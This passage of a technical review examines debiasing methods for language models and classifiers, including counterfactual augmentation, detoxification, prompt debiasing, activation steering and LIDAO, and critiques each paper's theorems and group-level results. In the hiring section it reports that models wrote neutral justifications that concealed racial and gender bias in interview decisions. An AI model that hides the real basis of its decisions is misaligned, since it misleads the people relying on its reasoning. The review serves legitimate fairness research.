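At a weight of 5, the method nearly equalised the "yes" predictions and slightly narrowed the error gap. But this was levelling down: both error rates rose, and the gap narrowed only because the error rate for women, which had been lower, rose more. The bound did not require this, because the base rates differ by 19.7 points and the baseline's error rates already summed to 27.5. Training can therefore harm both groups even where the theorem allows improvement. The smallest changes in the table may be noise, but the losses in accuracy at a weight of 50 are substantial.

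The paper also proves that if the true labels are nearly determined by the inputs and the best decision rule is similar for both groups, making the groups' representations alike also makes their error rates similar. Both error rates could still be higher than before.

### Removing group information within each true label

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) avoid the bound in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* by using two adversaries, one for people whose true label is "yes" and one for people whose true label is "no". For the helpline, one adversary predicts the group from the vectors of urgent messages and the other from the vectors of non-urgent messages. The vectors can then reflect that group A sends more urgent messages, and the encoder has to hide only the remaining differences. As with task-conditional LEACE, across all messages the vectors still carry some information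 about the group. He and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for linear scores that keep a task signal.

The method also changes the task loss. It minimises the miss rate m plus the false alarm rate f, so the rarer label counts as much as the more common one. (In practice, training uses a smooth approximation.)

Suppose that within each true label the two groups' vectors have exactly the same distribution. Any classifier that uses the vectors then has the same m and the same f for both groups, so their true positive rates are equal. A group with base rate b has the error rate

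b · m + (1 − b) · f

Three results follow for such a classifier:

- The groups' shares of "yes" predictions differ by no more than their base rates do.
- The two error rates differ by exactly |b₁ − b₂| · |m − f|.
- Neither error rate exceeds m + f, so their sum is at most 2(m + f).

The earlier lower bound on the sum of error rates falls to zero, so perfect removal no longer forces an error. But these results describe only the new classifier, and none of them contains the baseline's error rates. Here is a possible outcome for the helpline, this time with a baseline that misses more urgent messages from group B:

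| | Misses, A | Misses, B | False alarms, A | False alarms, B | Error, A | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Conditional removal | 20% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 18% | 16.5% |

The gap in true positive rates has closed, the gap in error rates has halved, and all three results hold. But both groups have a higher error rate than before, and neither kind of error has become less frequent for group B.

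A developer could use the third result to show that neither group is harmed, by showing that m + f is no higher than either group's old error rate. But measuring m and f requires labelled test data for both groups, and a developer with that data could more simply compare each group's old and new error rates.

The theorems also assume that the vectors match exactly within each label, and the two adversaries cannot ensure this any better than one can. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the same census records. At the highest weight, it reduced the error gap from about 12 points to almost zero, but the sum of the two error rates rose. The error rate must therefore have risen for the gender that started with the lower one.

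## Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the texts a model learns from, whereas projection and adversarial training change the vectors inside it. Engineers copy each training text, swap the words that reveal a protected attribute, keep the label and train on both versions. If this works, the model makes the same prediction whichever version it reads, but this doesn't determine how many errors it makes for each group.

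### Swapping the words

An engineer training a profession classifier might start with this biography and add a copy:

- Original: "She operates on children, and her patients adore her." Label: surgeon.
- Copy: "He operates on children, and his patients adore him." Label: surgeon.

In the enlarged data, each profession appears equally often with each pronoun, so the pronoun alone no longer helps predict the label. Engineers can augment a language model's training text in the same way, so that it refers to doctors as "she" as often as "he".

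According to *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), the best-known versions of the method use a dictionary of word pairs, usually compiled by hand. A dictionary alone is not enough even for the short biography above, because "her" becomes "his" in one place and "him" in another. Names also reveal gender. In *It's All in the Name* (2019), Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues proposed a version that also swaps first names.

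Many languages mark gender on nouns, adjectives and verbs. In Spanish, the feminine of "el profesor cansado" (the tired teacher) is "la profesora cansada", so a program that swaps only the noun produces an ungrammatical phrase. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that parses the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must change, and generates their new forms. The program chose the right word form 90 percent of the time in Spanish and 87 percent in Hebrew. In tests on four languages, it reduced gender stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022).

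Swapping words can produce a sentence that is grammatical but false or meaningless. "She gave birth to twins" becomes "He gave birth to twins", and a program that swaps "black" and "white" to balance race will also change "black coffee" to "white coffee". Swapping "church" and "mosque" without changing related words can put a priest in a mosque.

### What the method can promise

Let x be a text, s(x) its swapped version and y its label. Augmentation trains the model f on both (x, y) and (s(x), y). Suppose that every swap is correct, meaning that the label is also true of the swapped text, and that the model fits all the enlarged data. Then, for every training text,

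f(x) = y = f(s(x))

This is an exact guarantee on the fitting data, not on new texts, and it covers only the words that the program swaps.

Real texts do not always determine their labels, so a perfect fit may be impossible. The best possible predictor for the enlarged data is still easy to derive. Let P(x) be the frequency of text x in the original data, and p(y | x) the share of its occurrences that have label y. In the enlarged data, x occurs both as an original and as a copy of s(x). If swapping twice restores the original text, the best prediction is

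q(y | x) = [P(x) p(y | x) + P(s(x)) p(y | s(x))] / [P(x) + P(s(x))]

Exchanging x and s(x) leaves this formula unchanged, so the predictor is swap-invariant, meaning it gives both versions the same prediction. That prediction is an average of the two original predictions, weighted by how often each version occurs, so the prediction for the rarer version usually changes more.

Augmentation averages the label probabilities of the original and swapped versions of a text. If those probabilities are the same, the ideal predictor's expected log loss doesn't change for any group, but if they differ, it rises for both versions. Suppose a clinic's model reads patients' messages and predicts whether a 25-year-old with sudden pain low in the belly needs a pregnancy test. Nine in ten of the women need one, and none of the men do. If messages from women and men are equally common, augmentation leads the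 model to predict a 45 percent chance for everyone.

### A swap-invariant model with a larger gap

Augmentation can also harm a group when every swapped text is plausible. In this invented example, each biography contains a pronoun and either the word "operates" or the word "clinic":

| Biographies | Surgeons | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Women, "operates" | 60 | 0 |
| Women, "clinic" | 40 | 10 |
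| Men, "operates" | 90 | 0 |
| Men, "clinic" | 10 | 100 |

The best classifier for these data labels anyone whose text contains "operates" as a surgeon. If the text contains "clinic", the classifier uses the pronoun, and labels women as surgeons and men as physicians. It correctly labels all 100 female surgeons and 90 of the 100 male surgeons, and its accuracy is 91 percent for women and 95 percent for men.

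After augmentation, each pronoun occurs with "clinic" in 50 biographies of surgeons and 110 of physicians. The best classifier now labels everyone whose biography contains "clinic" as a physician. It ignores gender, but it still recognises 90 of the male surgeons and only 60 of the female ones. Its accuracy stays at 95 percent for men but falls to 64 percent for women, who already had the lower accuracy, so the gap grows from 4 points to 31.

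Swapping pronouns does not change a biography's subject matter, which in this data differs between women and men in the same profession. Augmentation also changes the mix of training texts. Almost two-thirds of the biographies with "she" are now rewritten biographies of men.

With other data, augmentation can help. A classifier trained on few examples of female surgeons may wrongly treat "she" as strong evidence against "surgeon", and the gender-swapped copies correct that. In Zhu and colleagues' test, results improved for both male and female dietitians.

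Dialect is harder still, because no list of word pairs turns one dialect into another when their speakers may differ in grammar, spelling and topics. Swapping "he" and "she" also usually changes whom a text is about, not who wrote it, so it does little to reduce gaps in how well a chatbot serves different groups of users.

### Early tests measured stereotypes

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared augmentation with four other methods. They trained existing language models further on Wikipedia sentences with swapped copies. They then used two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which count how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal score is 50 percent. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and the average score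 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These are the results for gender:

| Model | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.28 → 59.61 | 57.25 → 56.11 | 4.47 → 4.10 | 77.74 → 77.52 |
| GPT-2 | 62.65 → 64.02 | 56.87 → 56.87 | 30.16 → 35.34 | 73.01 → 74.21 |

Augmentation barely changed the stereotype scores, and GPT-2 became noticeably worse at predicting text. BERT became better, which Meade and colleagues attribute to the additional training on Wikipedia. The largest improvement from augmentation was for GPT-2 and religion, where the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 62.86 to 51.43. But that test has only 105 sentence pairs about religion, so the model preferred the more stereotypical sentence in 12 fewer pairs.

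A model that chooses at random scores 50, the ideal score, on both benchmarks. A better stereotype score may therefore mean only that the model has become worse at language. The researchers did not study harm to people, and the GLUE averages do not show performance by group.

### Hate-speech detection

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about group performance. It compares six debiasing methods on two related models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to label online comments as toxic or harmless. The test set for race had equal numbers of comments mentioning Black people and comments mentioning white people.

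They measured swap sensitivity by replacing the group words in each comment and recording how much the model's probability for its original prediction changed. They also measured gaps in accuracy, false positives (harmless comments labelled toxic) and false negatives (toxic comments labelled harmless). These are the results for BERT and race on Civil Comments, one of their two datasets, in percent or percentage points. Causal-Debias is a method that changes the training procedure.

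| Method | Swap sensitivity | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.17 | 78.38 | 2.05 | 0.50 | 10.04 |
| Augmentation | 0.50 | 76.83 | 2.35 | 5.88 | 18.45 |
| Causal-Debias | 3.83 | 78.80 | 0.00 | 3.90 | 7.98 |

Augmentation cut swap sensitivity by more than four-fifths, as intended, but all three gaps widened. Causal-Debias made the model slightly more sensitive to swaps, yet it closed the accuracy gap and narrowed the false negative gap.

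Because the groups are the same size, the average accuracy and the gap determine the two groups' accuracies, but not which group has which. The accuracies were 79.4 and 77.4 percent before augmentation, and 78.0 and 75.7 percent after. If the same group stayed ahead, both groups lost about 1.5 percentage points. If the order reversed, one group lost almost four points and the other gained less than one. Causal-Debias brought both groups to 78.8 percent, which meets base satisfaction for accuracy but not advanced satisfaction.

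Wang and colleagues trained both BERT and RoBERTa on data about race alone and, separately, on data that also covered gender and religion. The false positive and false negative gaps for race widened in all four cases, possibly because comments about the two groups differ in their other words and the original models had used the race words partly to adjust for this.

Results for gender and religion were more mixed. BERT's false negative gap for gender, for example, fell from 11.98 to 7.57 points. But on Civil Comments, average accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of attribute, model and training data. At least one group therefore lost accuracy each time, so augmentation never met the non-harm condition on this test set. Some of the drops in average accuracy were tiny, the smallest being 0.03 points. On the second dataset, Jigsaw, average accuracy fell in eight combinations, rose in two and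 did not change in two.

Part of the loss may come from the experiment's design. The researchers trained every debiased model on the same number of examples as the original model, so swapped copies may have replaced genuine comments. Adding the copies to the full dataset might reduce the loss.

### Contrastive augmentation and losses in other abilities

In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) tested whether debiasing makes models that write text perform worse. Llama-2-7B's truthfulness score, assigned by another language model, fell from 80.42 to 39.53 after augmentation with race swaps, but only to 75.52 after gender swaps. However, race swaps also raised the answers' word overlap with human-written ones from 0.29 to 0.52, so the two measures of answer quality moved in opposite directions. Phi-2, a smaller model, fell from 44.0 to 38.9 percent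 on psychology questions after gender swaps, while Llama-2 rose from 15.6 to 17.0 percent on law.

The researchers' own method, contrastive augmentation, does not swap groups. It gives the model good and bad versions of the same text. The good versions come from translating a text into German, French or Spanish and back. The bad ones include toxic rewrites and texts with the wrong names or numbers. Training then adds a second term to the usual loss:

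L = L(text prediction) + α · L(contrast)

The contrast term is small when the model's vectors for matching good versions are close together and those for bad versions are further away. The researchers set α to 4 and tested the models on summarising Reddit posts. They scored each summary for toxicity and for faithfulness, meaning how accurately it preserves the post's content.

| Model and method | Toxicity | Faithfulness |
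|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.048 | 0.118 |
| GPT-2, gender swaps | 0.007 | 0.061 |
| GPT-2, contrastive | 0.041 | 0.136 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| Llama-2-7B, gender swaps | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| Llama-2-7B, contrastive | 0.068 | 0.325 |

Gender swaps reduced toxicity much more, but they halved GPT-2's faithfulness. The contrastive method improved both scores. Some of Llama-2's large gain in faithfulness may come from practice at summarizing, because the contrastive models trained on 18,000 pairs of posts and summaries and the unmodified models did not. The results show that a model can become less toxic without becoming less faithful on average. Korkmaz and colleagues did not compare groups, so the results do not show that every group benefits.

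### Training a model to equalise its predictions

Augmentation encourages swap-invariance indirectly, through the labels. Engineers can also train for it directly. HEIMAT, a method that Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, introduced, works in two stages:

1. The model completes prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a young woman who often appears in a hospital. Its answers reveal which groups it associates with which situations. The program then builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention.
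2. Training adjusts the model so that it makes the same predictions for every prompt in a set.

For n prompts with predicted distributions p₁ to pₙ over the next word, and p̄ as their average, the loss is

L = (1/n) · [KL(p₁ ‖ p̄) + … + KL(pₙ ‖ p̄)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero only if all the predictions in the set are identical. But a model that predicts "teacher" after every prompt also has zero loss, since the loss does not depend on whether the predictions are correct.

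The method did not make the tested models useless in this way. BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs fell from 58.01 to 50.00, while its GLUE average fell only from 79.24 to 79.09. Llama-2's gender score fell from 60.30 to 54.07, and its GLUE average from 52.31 to 52.00.

Training only on gender and race also changed the models' scores for other stereotypes. BERT's score for sexual orientation moved closer to 50, from 67.92 to 45.24, but its score for age moved further away, from 55.23 to 63.22. In CamemBERT, a French model, the score for disability rose from 62.12 to 77.27.

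Lan and colleagues acknowledge that some associations are harmless knowledge, for example that Christians are more likely than others to be in a church. Training a model to ignore such facts makes it less accurate about the people they describe.

### Can one source of bias be corrected at no cost?

In *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) distinguish two sources of gender bias in a language model: the vectors with which it first encodes words and the later layers that process them. They argue that correcting only the word vectors removes the first source without making the model worse.

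Let Y be the model's probability of "he" as opposed to "she" after an occupation word. Let x be the word's current vector and k the current later layers, with x₀ and k₀ as their correct values. The theorem splits the total bias in two:

E(Y | x, k) − E(Y | x₀, k₀) = [E(Y | x, k) − E(Y | x₀, k)] + [E(Y | x₀, k) − E(Y | x₀, k₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the wrong vector and the second is the effect of the wrong layers. The equation always holds, because it only subtracts a term and adds it back. It shows that engineers can change the vectors without changing the layers, but not that the model will predict text equally well afterwards. The paper relies on earlier literature for that claim.

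The method also does not isolate the first bracket. Nobody knows the correct vector x₀, so Liu and colleagues adjust each occupation's vector until the existing layers make "he" and "she" equally likely. This assumes that the existing layers would give 50 percent if the vector were correct, which sets the second bracket to zero. If the layers are biased, the method distorts the vector to compensate.

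The 50 percent target also raises a model's average loss when one pronoun is more common in real text. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" in 80 percent of real texts, a model that gives "she" a probability of 80 percent has an average loss of 0.72 bits on that pronoun, while a model that gives it 50 percent has a loss of 1 bit. The gap between the groups closes because the loss falls from 2.32 bits to 1 for sentences about male nurses but rises from 0.32 to 1 for those about female nurses.

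The researchers tested their method on four sizes of GPT-2:

| GPT-2 model | Perplexity | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.17 → 26.28 | 55.77 → 49.02 |
| Medium | 18.46 → 36.92 | 53.66 → 46.34 |
| Large | 16.44 → 16.53 | 52.08 → 50.00 |
| XL | 14.79 → 14.96 | 55.10 → 51.02 |

The method brought the large and XL models' stereotype scores close to 50 with very little loss in performance. For the medium model, perplexity doubled, and the stereotype score ended exactly as far below 50 as it had started above. Shared word fragments may have contributed to these side effects. GPT-2 splits rarer words into pieces, and "jeweler" and "entertainer" share their last piece, so changing that piece's vector affects every other word that contains it.

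None of these tests compares how well the models perform for women and men. They support the narrower claim that editing a few word vectors can reduce some stereotypes in some models with little average loss in performance.

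## Debiasing generative models: effects on untargeted groups and abilities

A generative model uses the same weights for every answer, so a change aimed at one stereotype can also affect other stereotypes and unrelated abilities. Lan and colleagues saw this in BERT, whose score for age stereotypes got worse after debiasing training on gender and race. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such side effects systematically and found many. Their scores cannot show whether any group of users got worse answers, but an older study found that detoxified models did worse on African American English. Several recent papers report debiasing with few or no side effects, though they measure side effects only on average.

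### Targeting one stereotype and measuring four

Chand, Baca and Ferrara took ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and applied four methods to each:

- Logit steering applies Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection to the vectors in the model's second-to-last layer, using pairs such as "He is" and "She is".
- Activation patching does the same in the last five layers.
- Prompt debiasing puts an instruction before the text, such as a request to treat all genders equally.
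- BiasEdit trains small networks that adjust weights in the second-to-last layer until stereotyped and contrary sentences are equally likely.

Each method targeted gender, profession, race or religion, and the researchers then measured all four with StereoSet. An item in this benchmark has a context, such as "My neighbor is Hispanic", and three possible next sentences. One is stereotyped ("He doesn't speak English"), one contradicts the stereotype and one is unrelated ("Dogs have funny tails"). The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of stereotyped choices, ideally 50, as in Meade and colleagues' tests. The language modeling score (LMS) is the percentage for which it finds at least one of the two related sentences more likely than the unrelated one. A third score, ICAT, combines them:

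ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If debiasing lowers the SS to 55 and the LMS to 80, the ICAT is still 72, because the loss of coherence cancels out the weaker stereotype. The formula is also lenient. A model that ranks the three sentences at random puts the unrelated one first only a third of the time, so its LMS and its ICAT are both about 67. (The paper gives 50 for such a model, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

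The study tested 160 interventions, applying four debiasing methods to ten models for each of four target categories. The ICAT score for the targeted category improved significantly in 33 of them (20.6 percent). Each intervention also had three untargeted categories, and the score worsened significantly in about 151 of those 480 measurements (31.5 percent). The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one counts improvements on the target and the other counts declines elsewhere, but they show that side effects are common.

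Some interventions harmed the category they targeted. When profession was targeted, the ICAT for profession fell by 3.16 points on average, and when race was targeted, the ICAT fell by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. The paper reports that both falls for profession are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. However, with 16 pairs of targeted and measured categories, chance would produce almost one such result on average.

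BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5 percent of runs, compared with 45 percent for prompt debiasing, 42.5 percent for activation patching and 35 percent for logit steering. BiasEdit had an advantage because the researchers trained it on StereoSet items. Logit steering may have had a handicap because they computed the direction from the model's last layer but removed it from the layer before. The percentages include every run in which the score fell, even if it fell well below 50.

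Smaller models generally lost more coherence. In one BiasEdit run that greatly reduced stereotyping in an untargeted category, the LMS fell by more than 20 percent. On average, Qwen2.5-3B became more stereotyped and less coherent.

The categories are also of very unequal size:

| Category | Items | Effect of one item on the stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 0.10 points |
| Profession | 827 | 0.12 points |
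| Gender | 242 | 0.41 points |
| Religion | 78 | 1.28 points |

Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest losses among the untargeted categories. Chand and colleagues suggest that this is because models entangle religion with race and gender, but they also acknowledge that scores for a small category would swing more anyway. With an LMS of 90, a single religion item can move the ICAT by 2.3 points. Their data can't separate the two explanations.

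These scores measure which sentences a model prefers and whether it recognises a sensible continuation. A lower LMS for profession means the model has become worse at continuing texts about people's jobs. It doesn't show which professions had the largest decline, or whether the model now answers nurses' questions less accurately than lawyers'.

### Detoxified models and African American English

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured something closer to service. Detoxification aims to stop a model from producing insults and slurs. It isn't meant to close a gap between groups, but it uses many of the same techniques as debiasing. The researchers applied four methods to GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019:

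- DAPT trains the model further on nontoxic text.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal vectors while it writes.
- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on nontoxic text.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

They tested the models on nontoxic tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and on equivalent tweets in what they call White-aligned English. A third set of nontoxic tweets mentioned minority identities, using words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They mainly measured perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits per token (a word or word fragment), so each extra bit of loss doubles the perplexity.

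PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities, which adds 1.1 and 2.1 bits per token. The clearest figures for AAE come from GeDi, which made the model worse for both groups and widened the gap between them. Before detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English, a gap of 1.6 bits per token. At the strongest setting, it was about 400 times as high, a gap of 8.6 bits.

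That last figure is an extreme case, since GeDi's perplexity becomes almost infinite at its recommended setting. Part of the general loss probably also comes from training the methods on news-site comments and testing them on tweets. A human evaluation still gave similar results. The models continued 50 tweets in each dialect, and three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower for AAE prompts. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi for staying on topic half as often with AAE prompts as with White-aligned ones.

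Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the labels in the toxicity data. Crowdworkers who don't know AAE often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on these labels treats the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity, and detoxification then steers the model away from both. Stronger detoxification makes this worse. Unfamiliarity with AAE may also have affected the crowdworkers who judged the continuations, but it can't explain the perplexity results, which involve no human judges.

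Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version on questions written in AAE. Removing the safeguards did not improve accuracy, which fell by about 1 percent, but it made the model adapt its style more strongly to the dialect. The comparison used only AAE questions, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards changed the gap between dialects.

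*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) found that safety training consistently reduced models' usefulness more for users of other languages than for users of English. It compared safety-trained models with versions from which the researchers had removed the safety training. The removal may have slightly altered other abilities too, so the researchers suggest training matching models from scratch, with and without safety training, as a cleaner test. Their results concern languages, and the loss could be distributed differently among dialects of English.

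### Debiasing by instruction

Telling a model to avoid bias can make it much less accurate. In *Mitigating Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five published anti-bias prompts on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about pairs of people. Some of the questions can't be answered from the text, such as who did well in high school when the text mentions only a cashier and a lawyer. Others include the information needed to answer. For Llama-3-8B, the prompts lowered the bias score by 64.6 percent on average and accuracy on the answerable questions by 37.2 percent. With the worst prompt, the bias score fell from 0.138 to 0.019 and accuracy fell from 86.3 to 4.2 percent.

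The paper's own method, MOMA, uses one model call to mask the words that identify social groups and another to add balancing adjectives, so the cashier might be described as "knowledgeable". It lowered bias by up to 87.7 percent and accuracy by at most 6.8 percent. The stated aim is an output that is "Pareto superior" to the original, meaning that at least one indicator improves and none gets worse, so any fall in accuracy fails that test. The indicators are accuracy and bias measured across everyone together, which means that even a result that passed could leave one group with worse answers.

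### Self-Debias: no loss on two average benchmarks

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, trained a model to correct biased reasoning while it works through a question. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model, and trained it in three stages:

1. The model learns from 10,000 BBQ questions with unbiased reasoning written by GPT-4o. It learns both to write such reasoning directly and to repair a biased answer.
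2. The model sees a biased and an unbiased continuation of the same reasoning, and training rewards it for making the unbiased one more likely.
3. The model answers 5,000 new questions and revises each answer several times. If the last revisions agree, they become new training examples.

The second stage includes a term that the paper calls a fairness regularizer. For a batch of B examples, let rᵢ be the margin by which training has raised the model's preference for the unbiased continuation of example i. The term is based on an index from research on computer networks:

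J = (r₁ + … + r_B)² / [B · (r₁² + … + r_B²)]

J equals 1 when all the margins are equal. It measures equality among training examples and doesn't measure whether the model serves women and men equally well. J can also rise when every margin shrinks. Margins of 4 and 2 give J = 0.9, while margins of 1 and 1 give J = 1, although both examples are worse off. A separate term that rewards larger margins works against this.

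After all three stages, accuracy on BBQ rose from 95.2 to 97.0 percent. The model also improved on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 83.7 to 93.1 percent, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 87.2 to 87.6 percent. Feng and colleagues conclude that debiasing incurred "no utility tax". The average scores support this conclusion, but neither ARC-Challenge nor GSM8K records who is asking or in which dialect, and the results table gives a single score for each test. Three of the other tests, on income, credit and toxic comments, could be scored separately for each group. Scores rose for income and credit and fell from 72.4 to 72.1 for toxic comments.

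The paper also reports that the method works on Llama-3.1-8B, but this is weak evidence. Of the 32 scores it gives for the trained Llama models before self-correction, 31 are identical to the corresponding Qwen scores. Scores from two different models would almost never match to a tenth of a point on so many tests, so the Llama table probably contains an error.

### Diffusion models: the settings matter too

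Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, several at a time if the user wants more speed. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, tested three such models on a version of BBQ in which the model writes out its reasoning. For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(stereotyped answers − contrary answers) / all answers

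Researchers tested three models for bias with questions that all offer "can't be determined" as an option, which is always the correct answer. They varied how many words the model filled in at once, the order in which it filled them in, and the block size. Across 24 combinations of these settings, each model's bias score changed by more than 40 percent, and the ranking of the models also changed. Certifying a model under one combination therefore doesn't certify it under another, even though the weights are the same.

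Training on other BBQ questions worked well. For LLaDA-8B, the average bias score over 11 social categories fell from 0.171 to 0.030 after ordinary fine-tuning, and to 0.001 when training also pushed the model to give words for different groups equal probability. Accuracy on questions with a definite answer rose from 94.2 to 99.0 percent with this addition, so the model had not learned to answer "can't be determined" every time. However, the test questions were the same kind as those it had trained on.

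A program compiled the lists of group words, and some of the lists are odd. One contains "gay", "queer" and "plumber", and another contains "old", "young" and "healthy". LLaDA-8B had no significant loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or on IFEval, a test of following instructions, even though making such words equally likely in every context could easily damage a model's knowledge. With fine-tuning, it had no significant loss on GSM8K either.

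Saito and colleagues conclude that a suitable method can debias a diffusion model without reducing its utility, but their appendix shows that the choice of method matters. In the other two models, every version trained by self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own later drafts, became significantly worse at GSM8K. Every such version of one of them, Dream-7B, also became worse at following instructions.

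The paper breaks down bias by category, which many others do not, but a category such as age pools questions about old and young people. Each of the three utility tests also gives only a single accuracy across all groups. The results therefore don't show whether older users, for instance, get worse help after debiasing.

### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or gender and asked whether to offer an interview. Instructions to avoid bias worked with simple prompts but failed when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In their written reasoning,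 the models gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias.

The researchers then used a variant of activation steering. In each layer, let u be the steering vector for two groups, computed after rescaling each coordinate, and let b be the midpoint between the groups' average positions along it. The edit replaces each vector v with

v − (v · u − b) u

so that every text has the same position, b, along u. Ordinary projection moves that position to zero, which can be far from anything the model has encountered. In early tests, it left some models, such as Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

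The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It worked even when the résumés gave no name and signalled race only through a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial examples, so these results are good evidence that the method works on new texts.

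After debiasing, accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 0.5 percent for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1 to 3.7 percent for Gemma-3. In settings that were already unbiased, the average share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 percent. Neither figure shows how closing a large gap affected each group. Suppose that a model selects 52 percent of Black candidates and 40 percent of equally qualified white candidates for interview. The gap disappears if both rates become 46 percent (a transfer), 40 percent (levelling down) or 52 percent (a Pareto improvement).

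If an employer has a fixed number of interviews, debiasing can raise one group's interview rate only by lowering another's, and requiring that no group be harmed would protect an advantage based only on race. Also, a higher interview rate, unlike higher accuracy, is not always better, because inviting people who have no chance of getting the job wastes their time and the employer's.

### LIDAO: a proof about tone and gender

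Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LIDAO*, asked how much a debiasing method must interfere with a model's writing. They call a model biased if a property g of its text, such as sentiment or toxicity, depends on the group a that the text mentions. The aim is zero mutual information, I(g; a) = 0, which means that knowing the group gives no information about the property.

Earlier methods achieved this by, for example, making every text positive or removing all references to gender. LIDAO proves that a weaker condition is enough. At each step, given the words so far, the next word may carry information about the group or about the tone, but not both. For example, "She is a brilliant surgeon" meets the condition if "she", which reveals the gender, carries no information about the tone, and "brilliant" adds no information about gender.

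The proof can run backwards from the end of the text. Let P be the words so far and x the next word. Then

I(g; a | P) ≤ I(g; a, x | P) = I(g; x | P) + I(g; a | P, x)

Once the text is complete, both g and a are fixed, so the last term is zero. If the next word carries no information about the tone, the second-to-last term is also zero, and so is the left side. If the word instead carries no information about the group, the same argument works with g and a swapped. Repeating this for each earlier word gives I(g; a) = 0, provided the text begins with a fixed start marker and the condition covers the first real word.

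The theorem proves that the earlier constraints were stricter than necessary. A weaker constraint permits more models, so the most fluent model it permits is at least as fluent as the most fluent one under the old constraint. The theorem does not limit how much fluency can fall compared with the original model, and it does not cover whether the text is correct or useful.

In practice, nobody can compute these quantities exactly, so LIDAO estimates them with a classifier and with the similarity between word vectors. At each step it reduces whichever of the two looks easier to remove. These are the results for gender, with the gaps multiplied by 100:

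| Model | Sentiment gap | Perplexity | Toxicity gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 4.41 → 0.32 | 22.17 → 27.49 | 9.35 → 9.88 | 22.17 → 31.45 |
| OPT | 0.98 → 0.03 | 23.62 → 40.16 | 0.78 → 0.00 | 23.62 → 37.17 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.39 → 2.96 | 27.40 → 30.87 | 12.64 → 10.16 | 27.40 → 28.01 |

LIDAO usually narrowed the gap, often with less damage than earlier methods. But the remaining gaps show that the guarantee does not hold once the approximations are made. The text also became less fluent in every case. The perplexities are averages over all texts, so they do not show whether texts about women lost more fluency than texts about men.

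The theorem also covers only groups that the generated text mentions. A user may write about a sister and get a discouraging reply that never refers to gender. For this case, Liu and colleagues prove a second bound, in which c is the prompt and x the reply:

I(g(x); a(c, x)) ≤ I(g(x); a(x)) + H(a(c, x) | a(x))

The last term is the uncertainty that remains about the group when you know only which group the reply mentions. If replies never mention gender, this term is as large as the total uncertainty about gender, and the bound permits any amount of bias. The problem also appeared in the experiments. When the researchers also counted the gender mentioned in the prompt, LIDAO widened all three gaps they measured for OPT. An extended version of the method did better, but it has no comparable guarantee.

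### Post-processing a closed model

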